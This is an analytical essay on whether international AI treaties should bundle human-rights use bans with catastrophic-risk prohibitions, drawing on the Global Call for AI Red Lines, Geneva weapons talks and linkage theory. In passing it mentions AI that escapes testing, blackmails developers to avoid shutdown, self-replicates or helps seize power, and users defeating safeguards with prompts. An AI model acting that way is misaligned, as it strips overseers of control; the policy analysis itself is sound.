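# Issue Linkage and the Bundling of Human-Rights and Catastrophic-Risk Provisions in International AI Agreements

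## The two kinds of AI prohibition and the dispute over joining them

Issue linkage means negotiating, joining or enforcing separate matters together, so that the outcome on one depends on the outcome on the other. A state may then accept something it dislikes to get something it wants. Governments and campaigners want to prohibit both uses of AI that violate people's rights, such as social scoring and mass surveillance, and AI systems that could cause mass death or escape human control. Negotiators could link these prohibitions in one international agreement or write a separate agreement for each, and it is unclear which would work better.

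### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a prominent appeal, includes both kinds of prohibition in the same list. Campaigners launched it on 22 September 2025, during the yearly session of the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society organisations manage it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. They use "red line" to mean a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers add that a future treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

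More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the campaign later counted over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who have warned about losing control of AI, as well as Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and the head of Reporters Without Borders. OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed.

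The organisers endorse no particular prohibition. They leave the wording to scientists and diplomats and offer ten examples, which they sort into "uses" (what people may do with AI) and "behaviors" (what the systems themselves may do). Sorting the same ten by the harm they guard against gives a different division:

| Example | Organisers' heading | Harm it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Rights violation |
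| Passing an AI off as a human | Use | Rights violation |
| Child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors | Use | Rights violation |
| Superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations | Use | Both |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use | Both |
| AI control of nuclear launch decisions | Use | Catastrophe |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack critical infrastructure | Behaviour | Catastrophe |
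| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Catastrophe |
| Self-replication or major self-improvement without authorisation | Behaviour | Catastrophe |
| Systems that nobody can shut down once control is lost | Behaviour | Catastrophe |

### Rights-based bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions

A rights-based use ban forbids uses of AI that violate human rights. One such use is social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct or personal traits and treating them worse because of the rating. Another is using manipulative AI to exploit a child or covertly steer a person's choices.

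The European Union already has bans of this kind in binding law. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) lists social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time biometric identification by police, for which the law allows exceptions. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. They all restrict how AI is applied to people, and none limits a system's capabilities.

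A catastrophic-risk prohibition forbids AI capabilities, behaviours or development that could cause mass harm or a loss of human control. A model that gives a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon would breach it, as would a system that copies itself onto new computers without permission.

Bans on uses and bans on behaviours usually bind different people. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, a ban on a use binds deployers and users, and the system may remain technically able to do the forbidden thing. A ban on a behaviour binds the developer, who must show before release that the system will not cross the line even when a user orders it to. The post compares this with nuclear power, where an operator has to prove a very low probability of failure before switching the plant on. It argues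 that developers of large language models probably cannot yet offer similar proof, because nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. Some lines are also much easier to draw than others. Self-replication is an identifiable act, whereas "power-seeking" might describe an AI agent that merely looks for faster internet access to finish its task.

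A government could find one kind of ban easy to accept and the other intolerable, because they restrict different actors. A ban on mass surveillance requires a state to restrain its own police and security services, while a ban on uncontrolled self-replication requires it to restrain AI companies on its territory. Most states have no company close to developing AI capable of such replication.

Some prohibitions fit both families. Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision, raise questions about the right to life and about who answers for an unlawful killing. If they are cheap and numerous enough, they are also a means of mass killing. The sponsors of a New York forum in September 2026 reflected both concerns. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) names six governments, the UN human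 rights office, the Red Cross and the institute itself, which is best known for its work on catastrophic risks. A rights-based ban on using AI for surveillance can also become a limit on the system's behaviour. One example in the OECD post is an AI agent designed so that it cannot track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asks it to.

Officials also cross the divide between the two kinds of prohibition. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". He asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines. As The Next Web observed, his threshold concerns capability, which the European bans do not address.

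### How a treaty comes about

An agreement on either kind of prohibition would pass through the same stages. States first settle what they will negotiate and how they will decide. Under consensus, any participating state can block a text by objecting. Under a voting rule, a majority can adopt a text over objections, and the usual default for a treaty conference is two-thirds.

Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 show how a veto can change the wording of an agreement. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the week in detail. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding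 protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During Friday night, the majority accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead of a "protocol". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

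NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries now have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. Løvold holds both the United States and Russia responsible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists also blame both countries, but mostly Russia. What happened to the text is generally called dilution, in which negotiators win consent by weakening an obligation through vaguer wording, exemptions, opt-outs or loss of binding force.

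Adopting a treaty by vote prevents any single state from blocking it, but states can still refuse to join. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Global Call's organisers cite that treaty and the 1997 ban on landmines as proof that middle powers and civil society can produce binding law without the largest military powers. Both treaties support that claim, but they are weaker evidence that such law restrains the powers that stay out.

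Adopting a treaty only fixes its text. A state then signs to show that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. It becomes bound when it ratifies, usually after its parliament approves. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent, a requirement that has blocked treaties presidents had signed. When joining, a state may enter a reservation, a declaration that a provision will not apply to it, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that supported only half of an agreement could try to use reservations to avoid the other half, so it matters whether the drafters allow them.

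A treaty enters into force, or starts to bind the states that have ratified it, when it meets the conditions set out in its text. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 particular states, and it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it.

Many international texts avoid these issues because they are not binding. The Asia Business Daily's *UN General Assembly Adopts First AI-Related Resolution* notes that the Assembly's unanimous 2024 resolution on AI has political weight but no legal force. The same is true of the Assembly's later resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which is recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. On the rights side, UNESCO's 193 member states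 adopted a non-binding recommendation in 2021 that rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, does bind the states that ratify it. It covers the compatibility of AI with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### How far the Call had got by December 2026

Governments have not reached the agreement the Call asked for, and with less than a month of 2026 left, there is no sign that they will. The organisers had also named two smaller steps for the end of the year. The General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could open treaty talks with a joint ministerial statement. Neither has happened, though something loosely similar to each has.

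The document closest to the ministerial statement is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan. They call for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. The text contains no prohibitions, opens no negotiations, and mentions international law but not human rights. Neither the United States nor China signed. President Trump told the General Assembly the same week that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), although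 he has since discussed guardrails with President Xi.

A UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft concerns the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and development. The United States, the European Union and Japan were among those against, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), which counts 42 abstentions, reports that the draft calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and that Belarus and North Korea were among its co-sponsors. The full Assembly will consider it in December. Evidently many kinds of government can accept a general promise to respect human rights, though a ban on a named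 surveillance practice would require much more of them.

The UN's leadership speaks as if the work has yet to begin. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year". Participants urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they also proposed shared regional pools of computing power, mainly for poorer countries.

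### Two claims about a bundle

No treaty text exists, so the treaty's contents are still open, including whether to bundle rights-based use bans and catastrophic-risk prohibitions in one agreement.

One argument for including rights provisions is that they strengthen the agreement. Few governments host a developer of the most capable models, and officials in the Global South, where governments differ widely on AI and on rights, may see a treaty about self-replicating systems as other countries' concern. But surveillance and manipulation can affect their citizens wherever the software comes from. On this view, covering those harms as well would give more governments a reason to join and civil-society groups a reason to campaign for the agreement. Broader support would also give it a legitimacy that a pact among a few rich or powerful states would lack.

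The rival claim is that human-rights provisions weaken the whole package or drive away the states whose consent matters most. These are the frontier powers, which host the leading developers, chiefly the United States and China. A government willing to outlaw AI help with bioweapons might refuse a treaty that also limits which cameras its police may use. Negotiators could keep that government in the talks by making the rights articles vaguer, but the other articles might then become vague too. If negotiators refused to change the rights articles, the government could walk out.

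Both claims could be true. A bundle might gain sixty governments and lose one, and whether that is a good exchange depends on which government it loses and what the agreement is for. A surveillance ban protects the residents of any state that complies with it, even if other states do not, but a ban on uncontrolled self-replication gives little protection to anyone if a country that trains the most capable models stays outside.

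How much the text demands is a separate question. The Geneva talks dealt with a single subject, and their wording still became weaker. A weak combined agreement would therefore not prove that bundling had weakened it. That would require comparing it with what the same governments would have accepted in two separate agreements.

Another issue is whether states comply with the agreements they sign. A security service can run a surveillance system in secret, and outsiders would need different evidence to detect it than to detect a forbidden training run in a data centre. If a state were caught violating one half of a bundled treaty, the other half might also be at risk, because a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend the treaty in whole or in part.

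Legitimacy is harder to observe than any of these. It concerns whether governments and publics that had little part in drafting the agreement accept that it may rightly constrain them. A state can sign under pressure while its officials and citizens see the agreement as imposed on them, and campaigners can admire a treaty that no frontier AI power will ever ratify.

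## What issue linkage is and the forms it takes

Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, uses "linkage" only when a state makes its conduct on one issue contingent on another state's conduct in a different area. Two subjects can therefore appear in the same treaty without being linked. For example, an AI treaty's articles on facial recognition and bioweapons would not be linked if a government could sign the treaty, ignore the facial recognition articles, and lose nothing under the bioweapons articles.

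Scholars worked out the idea around 1980. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) noted that most well-publicised linkages were attempts to use bargaining power from one area in others, and proposed a theory of linkage that benefits both sides. In 1983, James Sebenius published a study of how negotiators gain or lose by adding issues. Ernst Haas was more interested in what negotiators believe about the issues they link.

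### Tactical, fragmented and substantive linkage

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, worked with three kinds of linkage, which differ in the reason for joining the issues.

In tactical linkage, a party ties together issues that have no inherent connection to win a concession it could not get by negotiating on one issue alone. Weak states often use it. At the UN conference on the law of the sea, held from 1973 to 1982, developing countries wanted international control of deep-sea mining, and the maritime powers wanted free passage through straits. A rule on straits does not depend on a rule on mining, but the developing countries linked the two because they had no other way to win concessions from the stronger states.

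Fragmented linkage holds together a coalition whose members share a broad goal but disagree, or are unsure, about how the parts of their programme fit together and who will gain from each. The uncertainty helps because no member can be confident of doing better alone. In the 1970s the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, campaigned in this way for a New International Economic Order, a programme that covered commodity prices, debt and technology. Not everyone would classify the campaign as fragmented linkage. Robert Rothstein, on whose work Haas relied heavily, thought the commodity part of the programme was essentially tactical.

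Substantive linkage rests on the parties' shared knowledge that the issues affect each other and that a goal they all hold requires action on both. For example, development experts in the same period came to see patents, foreign investment and factory-building as parts of a single problem, technological self-reliance. But agreement among experts is not enough. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) quotes Haas's later remark that shared knowledge "not acknowledged by government remains irrelevant".

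### Negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage

Economists sort linkage by the stage at which it operates. In *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, Conconi (2018) takes this scheme from a review by Giovanni Maggi.

Negotiation linkage means bargaining over several issues in a single negotiation. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization, governments decided at the start that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a package. A country that wanted lower tariffs on its exports therefore also had to accept rules on patents and copyright.

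Enforcement linkage means punishing a violation in one area with sanctions in another. Some US trade agreements put their environmental clauses under the same dispute procedure as the commercial ones, so a government that fails to enforce its environmental laws can face trade sanctions.

Participation linkage uses one issue to get states to join an agreement on another. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would cut emissions and charge duties on imports from countries outside it. Vaaßen (2022) reports in *The scope of international agreements* that even small duties sustained a large club in Nordhaus's simulations, and that no effective coalition held without them.

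AI agreements could link issues at one stage without linking them at another. Diplomats could bargain over surveillance and self-replication in the same negotiations but write separate enforcement systems, so that a country caught using social scoring on its citizens would face no penalty under the rules on frontier training. States could also negotiate two treaties years apart and then deny advanced chips to any country that had not joined both.

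Linkage of any kind is less common than one might expect from the theory. Conconi notes that international negotiations usually deal with one policy area at a time. The likely reason is that each added issue or party makes bargaining slower and harder. A global agreement on both families of AI prohibition would involve many issues and many parties.

### Okinawa and Japanese textiles

Linkage can be a fair exchange or a form of pressure, and President Nixon's dealings with Japan over Okinawa and textiles between 1969 and 1971 had elements of both. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) reconstructs them from White House tapes and telephone transcripts. The United States had held Okinawa since the Second World War, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had publicly pledged to end the occupation. Nixon wanted to keep the right to use the island for nuclear weapons. For unrelated reasons, he also wanted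 Japan to limit its textile exports. Southern textile interests had helped elect him, and he feared that Congress would otherwise pass much broader trade barriers. He saw little economic value in the limits, and told his aides "Not at all" in answer to Henry Kissinger's question whether textiles were worth it.

Around May 1969, Nixon linked the negotiations over Okinawa and textiles, after the National Security Council had concluded that Japan would not give way on either issue alone. Kissinger and Prime Minister Sato's envoy, Kei Wakaizumi, scripted that November's summit through a secret channel. The Japanese side feared that any open link would weaken its bargaining position, so it insisted on discussing the two issues on separate days and keeping the textile promise secret.

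At the summit Sato secured Okinawa's return, accepted a secret provision on nuclear use, and promised to restrain textile exports. Domestic opposition then stopped him from delivering on textiles for almost two years. The White House reminded him that Southern senators could block the Okinawa treaty. In September 1971 Nixon told Japan's foreign minister that 15 October was the last date for an amicable settlement. When the minister asked what would happen then, Nixon replied that he could not say. Japan signed the textile agreement on 15 October, and the Senate approved the Okinawa treaty on 10 November.

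Whether this was coercion depends on what Japan faced if it refused. A link is coercive, rather than mutually beneficial, if the other side would make a state worse off for refusing. Musgrave's formal model assumes the foreign government can veto any package that is worse for it than the status quo, which implies that Japan gained something, even if Nixon, who set the agenda, gained more. The model fits the 1969 bargain but fits the ending less well, because by then Nixon was threatening sanctions and further delay. Kissinger also believed the United States could lose its bases on Okinawa altogether if it refused to negotiate over the island. Washington therefore had its own reasons to return Okinawa, and it was demanding concessions from Japan for a step it might have had to take anyway.

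Nixon refused to use the same tactic on Taiwan, whose textile exports were also growing fast. When his treasury secretary suggested threatening to withdraw US forces, Nixon told him not to let the idea surface because it would have endangered secret talks with Beijing. Canada was running a trade surplus, but Nixon had nothing to threaten it with, since the United States could not stop defending its neighbour. Coercive linkage requires a threat that a state can carry out without doing too much damage to its own interests. Few governments that might want a global surveillance ban have such a threat to use against Washington or Beijing. They can withhold their own participation, but this works only if the frontier powers value it.

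### Side payments, conditions and preambles

The Okinawa deal also contained side payments. Japan paid $405 million for improvements the US military had made to the island, and it secretly deposited $103 million interest-free at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Such payments compensate a state for a loss without requiring a decision on a second area of policy. Governments rarely pay each other cash for cooperation, according to Conconi, which is one reason they trade concessions across issues instead.

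Proposals for an AI treaty include both side payments and participation linkage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists incentives that researchers have suggested to attract signatories, including a joint international laboratory and restrictions on market access like those in the EU's AI Act. A place in the laboratory would be a side payment, while shutting non-members out of a market would be participation linkage. Neither incentive involves human rights, so a treaty could use them to attract more members without containing any rights provisions.

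Conditions on aid or trade come closer to linkage. The European Union gives developing countries lower tariffs and can withdraw them from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour. It offers further cuts to vulnerable countries that ratify a set of human-rights, labour and environmental conventions and accept monitoring. This counts as linkage under Stein's definition, since the EU makes its tariffs depend on another state's labour practices. But the EU alone sets the terms and can change them. A bundled AI treaty would also bind the governments that wrote it, so a government that demanded a surveillance ban would have to observe it at home.

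Mentioning human rights in a treaty's preamble does not create issue linkage. The mention can guide the interpretation of the articles that follow, but a state that disregards it neither gains nor loses anything under them. Even operative clauses can do little more. Conconi cites a comparison of 14 EU and 14 US trade agreements in which the EU's contained almost four times as many commitments on matters outside the World Trade Organization's mandate, such as labour standards, but many of the EU's commitments were not legally enforceable. An AI treaty could likewise include a chapter on rights without linking it to the provisions on catastrophic risk, so the number of rights articles in a draft is a poor measure of linkage.

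### Whether the two AI agendas belong together

If governments did join human rights and catastrophic risk with binding articles, we would still have to ask, as Haas does, whether the issues are connected or merely placed side by side.

Those who see a substantive link point to three shared causes. The first is concentrated power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes states gathering power through AI surveillance and automated administration, and companies gathering it through control of data and computing power. It treats the outcomes as similar because in both cases individuals lose agency and a few institutions gain control. The second cause is weak oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control, finds oversight scattered over partly overlapping instruments and judges companies' voluntary self-regulation inadequate where it matters most. People who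 investigate police technology make a similar complaint. The third cause is the opacity of the systems, which makes it hard for a court to examine why a model flagged a suspect or for a safety tester to examine why a model evaded an instruction.

The same remedy can sometimes also serve both the human-rights and catastrophic-risk agendas. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to limit risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". According to the same paper, the people assigned to oversee a system will probably seldom have real freedom to override it, which would weaken both the human-rights and catastrophic-risk provisions of a treaty that relied on such oversight.

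A sceptic can answer this by borrowing from Haas, who called the law of the sea package "premature" because its subjects were "united only by the fact that they are situated on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes that description in order to dispute it. Social scoring and self-replication may likewise be united only by the fact that both involve AI. Weak oversight is also a cause of nearly everything that goes wrong in government and industry, so if it were enough to make a link substantive, the treaty should cover tax fraud too. The shared causes have to be specific enough that acting on one problem changes the other.

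A city police force could build a surveillance system from cameras, a licence-plate database and an ordinary image-recognition model. Nothing in the system approaches a dangerous capability, and limits on frontier training would not cover it. A fully transparent system could track people just as well, so opacity is not the main problem. Nor is loss of control, because the harm comes from the system doing what its operators want. Concentrated power is the only specific cause left, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe. Anyone who claims that it leads to one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That explanation is missing for a single city's cameras when courts and elections still work.

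A model that can design pathogens, and that no government uses, is an even harder case for the substantive view. The danger is that too many people have access to the model, and the obvious remedy, restricting access, leaves more power with whoever controls it. A developer might also have to monitor what its users ask for. The human-rights and catastrophic-risk agendas then conflict, and the conflict itself links them, though arguments from shared causes tend to leave this link out. If safety rules require monitoring users, negotiators have good reason to settle in the same text how much monitoring is allowed. That argument supports privacy limits on the treaty's own enforcement, but not a ban on social scoring.

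The substantive case for linkage is strongest for an AI-enabled seizure of power. A head of government or a company's leadership could use AI systems to do the work of officials and soldiers who might have refused an unlawful order. They could also use surveillance to find opponents before they can organise, which would disable the means of correction that make ordinary concentrations of power reversible. The result would be a mass violation of rights and, if nobody can undo it, a catastrophe. A surveillance ban that the government actually observed would remove one of the tools, a prohibition on building systems that secretly serve one person would remove another, and each measure would make the other more useful. Yet none of the ten examples in the Global Call names a seizure of power, even though it is the harm that best connects the two halves of the list.

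A real causal connection would still not satisfy Haas, because governments have to accept it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies how tamper-resistant chips could support international rules, finds that states agree relatively more on avoiding loss of control than on broader notions of safety such as bias and misinformation. The paper does not discuss surveillance, but agreement there is probably harder to reach, because a government that regards its cameras as a source of public order will not accept an analysis that treats them as an early stage of catastrophe.

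Haas proposed classifying a negotiation by how the participants defined the items beforehand, whether they are regrouping them under a larger heading, and whether all of them are coming to accept a core idea behind it. In AI, the items were first discussed separately. UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's bans dealt with uses that harm people, while discussion of escape and self-replication grew up mostly among AI scientists and developers. Campaigners have since grouped both as "red lines", and Volker Türk's speech to the Human Rights Council suggests that some officials are doing the same. There is less sign that all the participants accept a core idea, since neither the frontier-model statement that Finland published nor the Russian draft at the UN combines the two kinds of prohibition. The bundle is therefore best described as fragmented linkage among campaigners, with a substantive core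 around surveillance and the seizure of power, while governments have so far linked very little.

### How long each kind of bundle would last

A tactical bundle lasts only while the interests that produced it stay the same, and its provisions are easy to separate because nobody believes that they depend on each other. It can also fail before signature, because a party that has raised a secondary demand for leverage can give it up once it has what it really wants. If advocates of catastrophic-risk rules add a surveillance ban mainly to collect signatures, they will be under pressure to drop it when a frontier power offers to sign without it. Rights advocates could do the same with the articles on self-replication.

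The law of the sea shows that such a package can survive, though not intact. Most industrial states stayed outside the convention until a 1994 agreement rewrote the deep-sea mining rules to suit them. The rules on straits stayed the same, but the states that had used linkage for leverage lost much of what they had obtained through it. In Okinawa the link lasted for more than two years without any formal text, but it served a single exchange, and nothing further depended on it once the treaty and the textile agreement were in place. Unlike that exchange, a prohibition on dangerous AI has to hold for decades.

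Agreements built on fragmented linkage should become outdated quickly, because uncertainty holds the coalition together and new knowledge can split it. If researchers found a dependable way to keep advanced systems under control, many of the scientists in the present coalition would have less reason to insist on a joint treaty, while the rights groups' concerns would be unchanged. A serious loss-of-control incident could also split the coalition if it led some governments to adopt a narrow safety agreement immediately and leave surveillance for later.

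A substantive bundle should be the hardest to dismantle, because its members would expect removing one part to damage the rest, but even this kind is not permanent. As Ruggie and colleagues summarise Haas's account, states keep assembling issues into "temporary wholes" and reassembling them as their understanding changes. Haas observed that experts largely agreed about nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s, when dissenters were few and had no place in policymaking, but that this agreement later broke down. He offered his categories as ideal types to think with, not as testable laws, so these are reasoned expectations about an AI treaty rather than forecasts with a track record.

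## How adding an issue can make or break an agreement

Whether a government accepts a bundle depends on what it gains or loses from each part and on what it could get by staying out.

### Linkage as exchange

Tollison and Willett explained linkage with the economic theory of exchange. People trade when each prefers what the other has, and governments can trade concessions for the same reason. Suppose an agreement on fishing is worth +4 to country A and −1 to country B, while an agreement on air pollution is worth −2 to A and +2 to B. B will refuse the fishing agreement and A will refuse the pollution agreement, so separate negotiations produce no agreement. A package of the two is worth +2 to A and +1 to B, so both have reason to sign.

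The pollution agreement takes the place of a side payment from A to B. Neither country has changed its mind about fishing or pollution. Similarly, a government could accept a ban on mass surveillance without believing that surveillance is wrong.

Trading concessions across two agreements works only if the losses fall on different countries. If one country lost from both, adding the second agreement would give it another reason to refuse. McKibben's *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies* (2008) uses the phrase "offsetting distributional patterns" for bargains in which different issues matter to different states. A broad agenda does not guarantee such a pattern, so someone has to check for one.

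The rule for joining fits on one line. Let v be the net value that state i places on part k of a package, after the costs of complying. Let t be any payment the state receives (negative if it pays), and let o be its outside option. State i joins if

$$\sum_k v_i(k) + t_i \ge o_i$$

Whether a state should sign a treaty depends on the treaty's net benefit to it, so it can rationally sign one that contains an article it detests. It can also refuse a treaty it mostly likes if one article would harm it more than all the others would help.

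### Adding and removing issues and parties

Much of the earlier work on negotiation took the agenda and the list of participants as given. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that negotiators choose both, and that this choice can decide the outcome. He analysed how the choice affects the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create such a zone where none existed, as the pollution agreement did for A and B, or enlarge an existing one. It can also shrink or destroy the zone.

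Sebenius also described how a powerful party can add an issue for one-sided gain. If the others badly need its signature, it can insist on an extra article that only it wants, and they may give in because losing the original deal would be worse. The agreement survives, but more of the benefit goes to the party that made the demand. Nixon's textile demand on Japan worked partly this way.

Changing the parties can matter as much as changing the issues. Sebenius gives the example of an owner selling a business of uncertain future value to a buyer who dislikes risk more than the owner does. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the business is worth 100 on average, and that the owner discounts this by 10 for risk and the buyer by 20. The owner will not sell for less than 90, and the buyer will not offer more than 80. In Sebenius's formula, the discount for risk rises with the square of a person's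 share. If four buyers like this one take a quarter each, each one's discount is a sixteenth of 20, or 1.25, and their combined discount is 5. Together they can offer up to 95, which makes a sale possible.

Extra members could help an AI agreement in the same way if they shared an uncertain cost, such as that of building an inspection system that might not work. But each new member also has its own condition for joining, which the agreement must then meet.

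### A worked example with four parties

An invented example shows how adding one issue to an agreement can bring one party in and drive another out. F1 and F2 are frontier powers, R is a bloc of rights-minded states, and D is a bloc of developing states. C is a set of catastrophic-risk prohibitions, and U is a set of bans on uses such as mass surveillance. Every party's outside option is worth zero. The values are illustrative and do not estimate what any real government wants.

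| Agreement | F1 | F2 | R | D | Who joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C alone | +4 | +3 | +2 | −1 | F1, F2, R |
| U alone | −2 | −5 | +4 | +2 | R, D |
| Full package | +2 | −2 | +6 | +1 | F1, R, D |
| Full package, with R paying F2 3 | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1 | All four |

D refuses C alone because it would take on burdens to prevent dangers it considers remote. It joins the full package because it gains more from U than it loses from C. F2 would sign C alone, but it leaves the full package because it would lose 5 from U and gain only 3 from C. C alone and the full package both end up with three members, so a count of signatures would not show that the package has lost a frontier power.

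F1 might leave as well, because its +4 for C presumably assumes that its rival F2 accepts the same limits. If C were worth only 1 to F1 without F2, the package would be worth −1 to F1. If F1 left, R and D would have a ban on surveillance and catastrophic-risk prohibitions that no frontier power had accepted.

A payment of at least 2 would make up F2's loss and could bring it back. If R pays it 3, all four parties prefer the package to no agreement. But both frontier powers would still prefer C alone, which gives F1 4 instead of 2 and F2 3 instead of 1. Larger payments cannot change this, because fully compensating the two frontier powers would cost 7, while R and D together gain only 5 from moving from C alone to the package. R gains 4, and D, which would otherwise have stayed out, gains 1. If C can work without R and D, the frontier powers can therefore sign it with each other and ignore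 U.

R also has reason to hesitate. It would pay 3 if the alternative were C alone or no agreement, but if it could join C and sign a separate treaty on U with D, it would get 6 without paying anyone. On these numbers, two separate treaties would give 4 to F1, 3 to F2, 6 to R and 2 to D, which is better for every party than the package with the payment. This assumes U is worth as much to R and D when no frontier power complies with it. That could be true of a ban that protects people from their own police, but not of one meant to stop companies in F2 from exporting surveillance tools.

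The case for the package is stronger if C depends on the other parties. Suppose that developers could escape C by moving their training runs to D. C alone might then be worth nothing to F1 and F2, and both would gain from the package with the payment. D's refusal to sign C alone would also be credible, because C alone leaves D worse off. However, a development benefit worth slightly more than 1 to D would bring it in without U.

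R would find it harder to insist on U. Even if R made equipment essential to chip factories, and the frontier powers needed R in C, F1 and F2 might not believe R's threat to walk away, because C is worth 2 to R. The parties that would gain the most from adding U therefore do not always have the power to demand it.

### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that each party knows the others' values, that the values of C and U add up, that parties can transfer benefits to each other, and that bargaining takes no time, money or effort. It also treats U as fixed, although negotiators could bargain over a weaker version.

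Governments have good reasons to misstate how much they would gain or lose from a provision. F2 needs a payment of only 2, but it can hold out for 3 if it convinces R that it would lose 6 from U. If F2 claims a loss of 8, R would have to pay 5 and would keep only 1, which is less than it gets from C alone, so R would drop U. F2 would also welcome that, because it preferred C alone from the start. R cannot tell from what F2 says whether F2 would never accept U or would accept it for a large enough payment. The same doubt would apply if Washington or Beijing declared that it could never accept limits on surveillance.

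A second issue can make such statements more informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which talk alone conveys nothing when states bargain over a single issue. When they bargain over two or more, talk alone can sometimes show which issue matters more to a state. This is probably because a government that says it cares most about surveillance also admits that it cares less about self-replication, and it could lose by saying so if this were untrue. In the example, R would learn from an honest ranking by F2 that F2 loses more from U than it gains from C, and so needs a payment. R would not learn how large the payment had to be.

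Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, cites the political scientist James Morrow's argument that the other side may read an offer of linkage as a sign of a weak bargaining position. If R offers F2 money to accept U, F2 learns how badly R wants U and can demand more.

The package may also be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. If U restricted the user monitoring that C relied on, the package would be worth less than 2 to F1. If U instead made an AI-enabled seizure of power harder, the package might be worth more than 6 to R. Enforcement also depends on such interactions. According to *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking helps states cooperate when the issues are separate or substitutes, but hinders cooperation when they are complements.

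R's payment to F2 may not work if F2's government values surveillance because it helps the government stay in power, since no sum of money compensates a leader for losing office. R's voters may also object to paying another state to stop spying on its own people. Mosley and Rosendorff (2024), in *A Domestic Political Economy of Package Treaties*, study how governments compensate workers and firms that lose from freer trade. They stress that governments need fiscal capacity to do this, and that the losers must matter to the government's political survival. A payment between states would similarly require R to have the money and leaders who gain politically from spending it. D could hardly pay instead, since poorer countries generally face higher borrowing costs.

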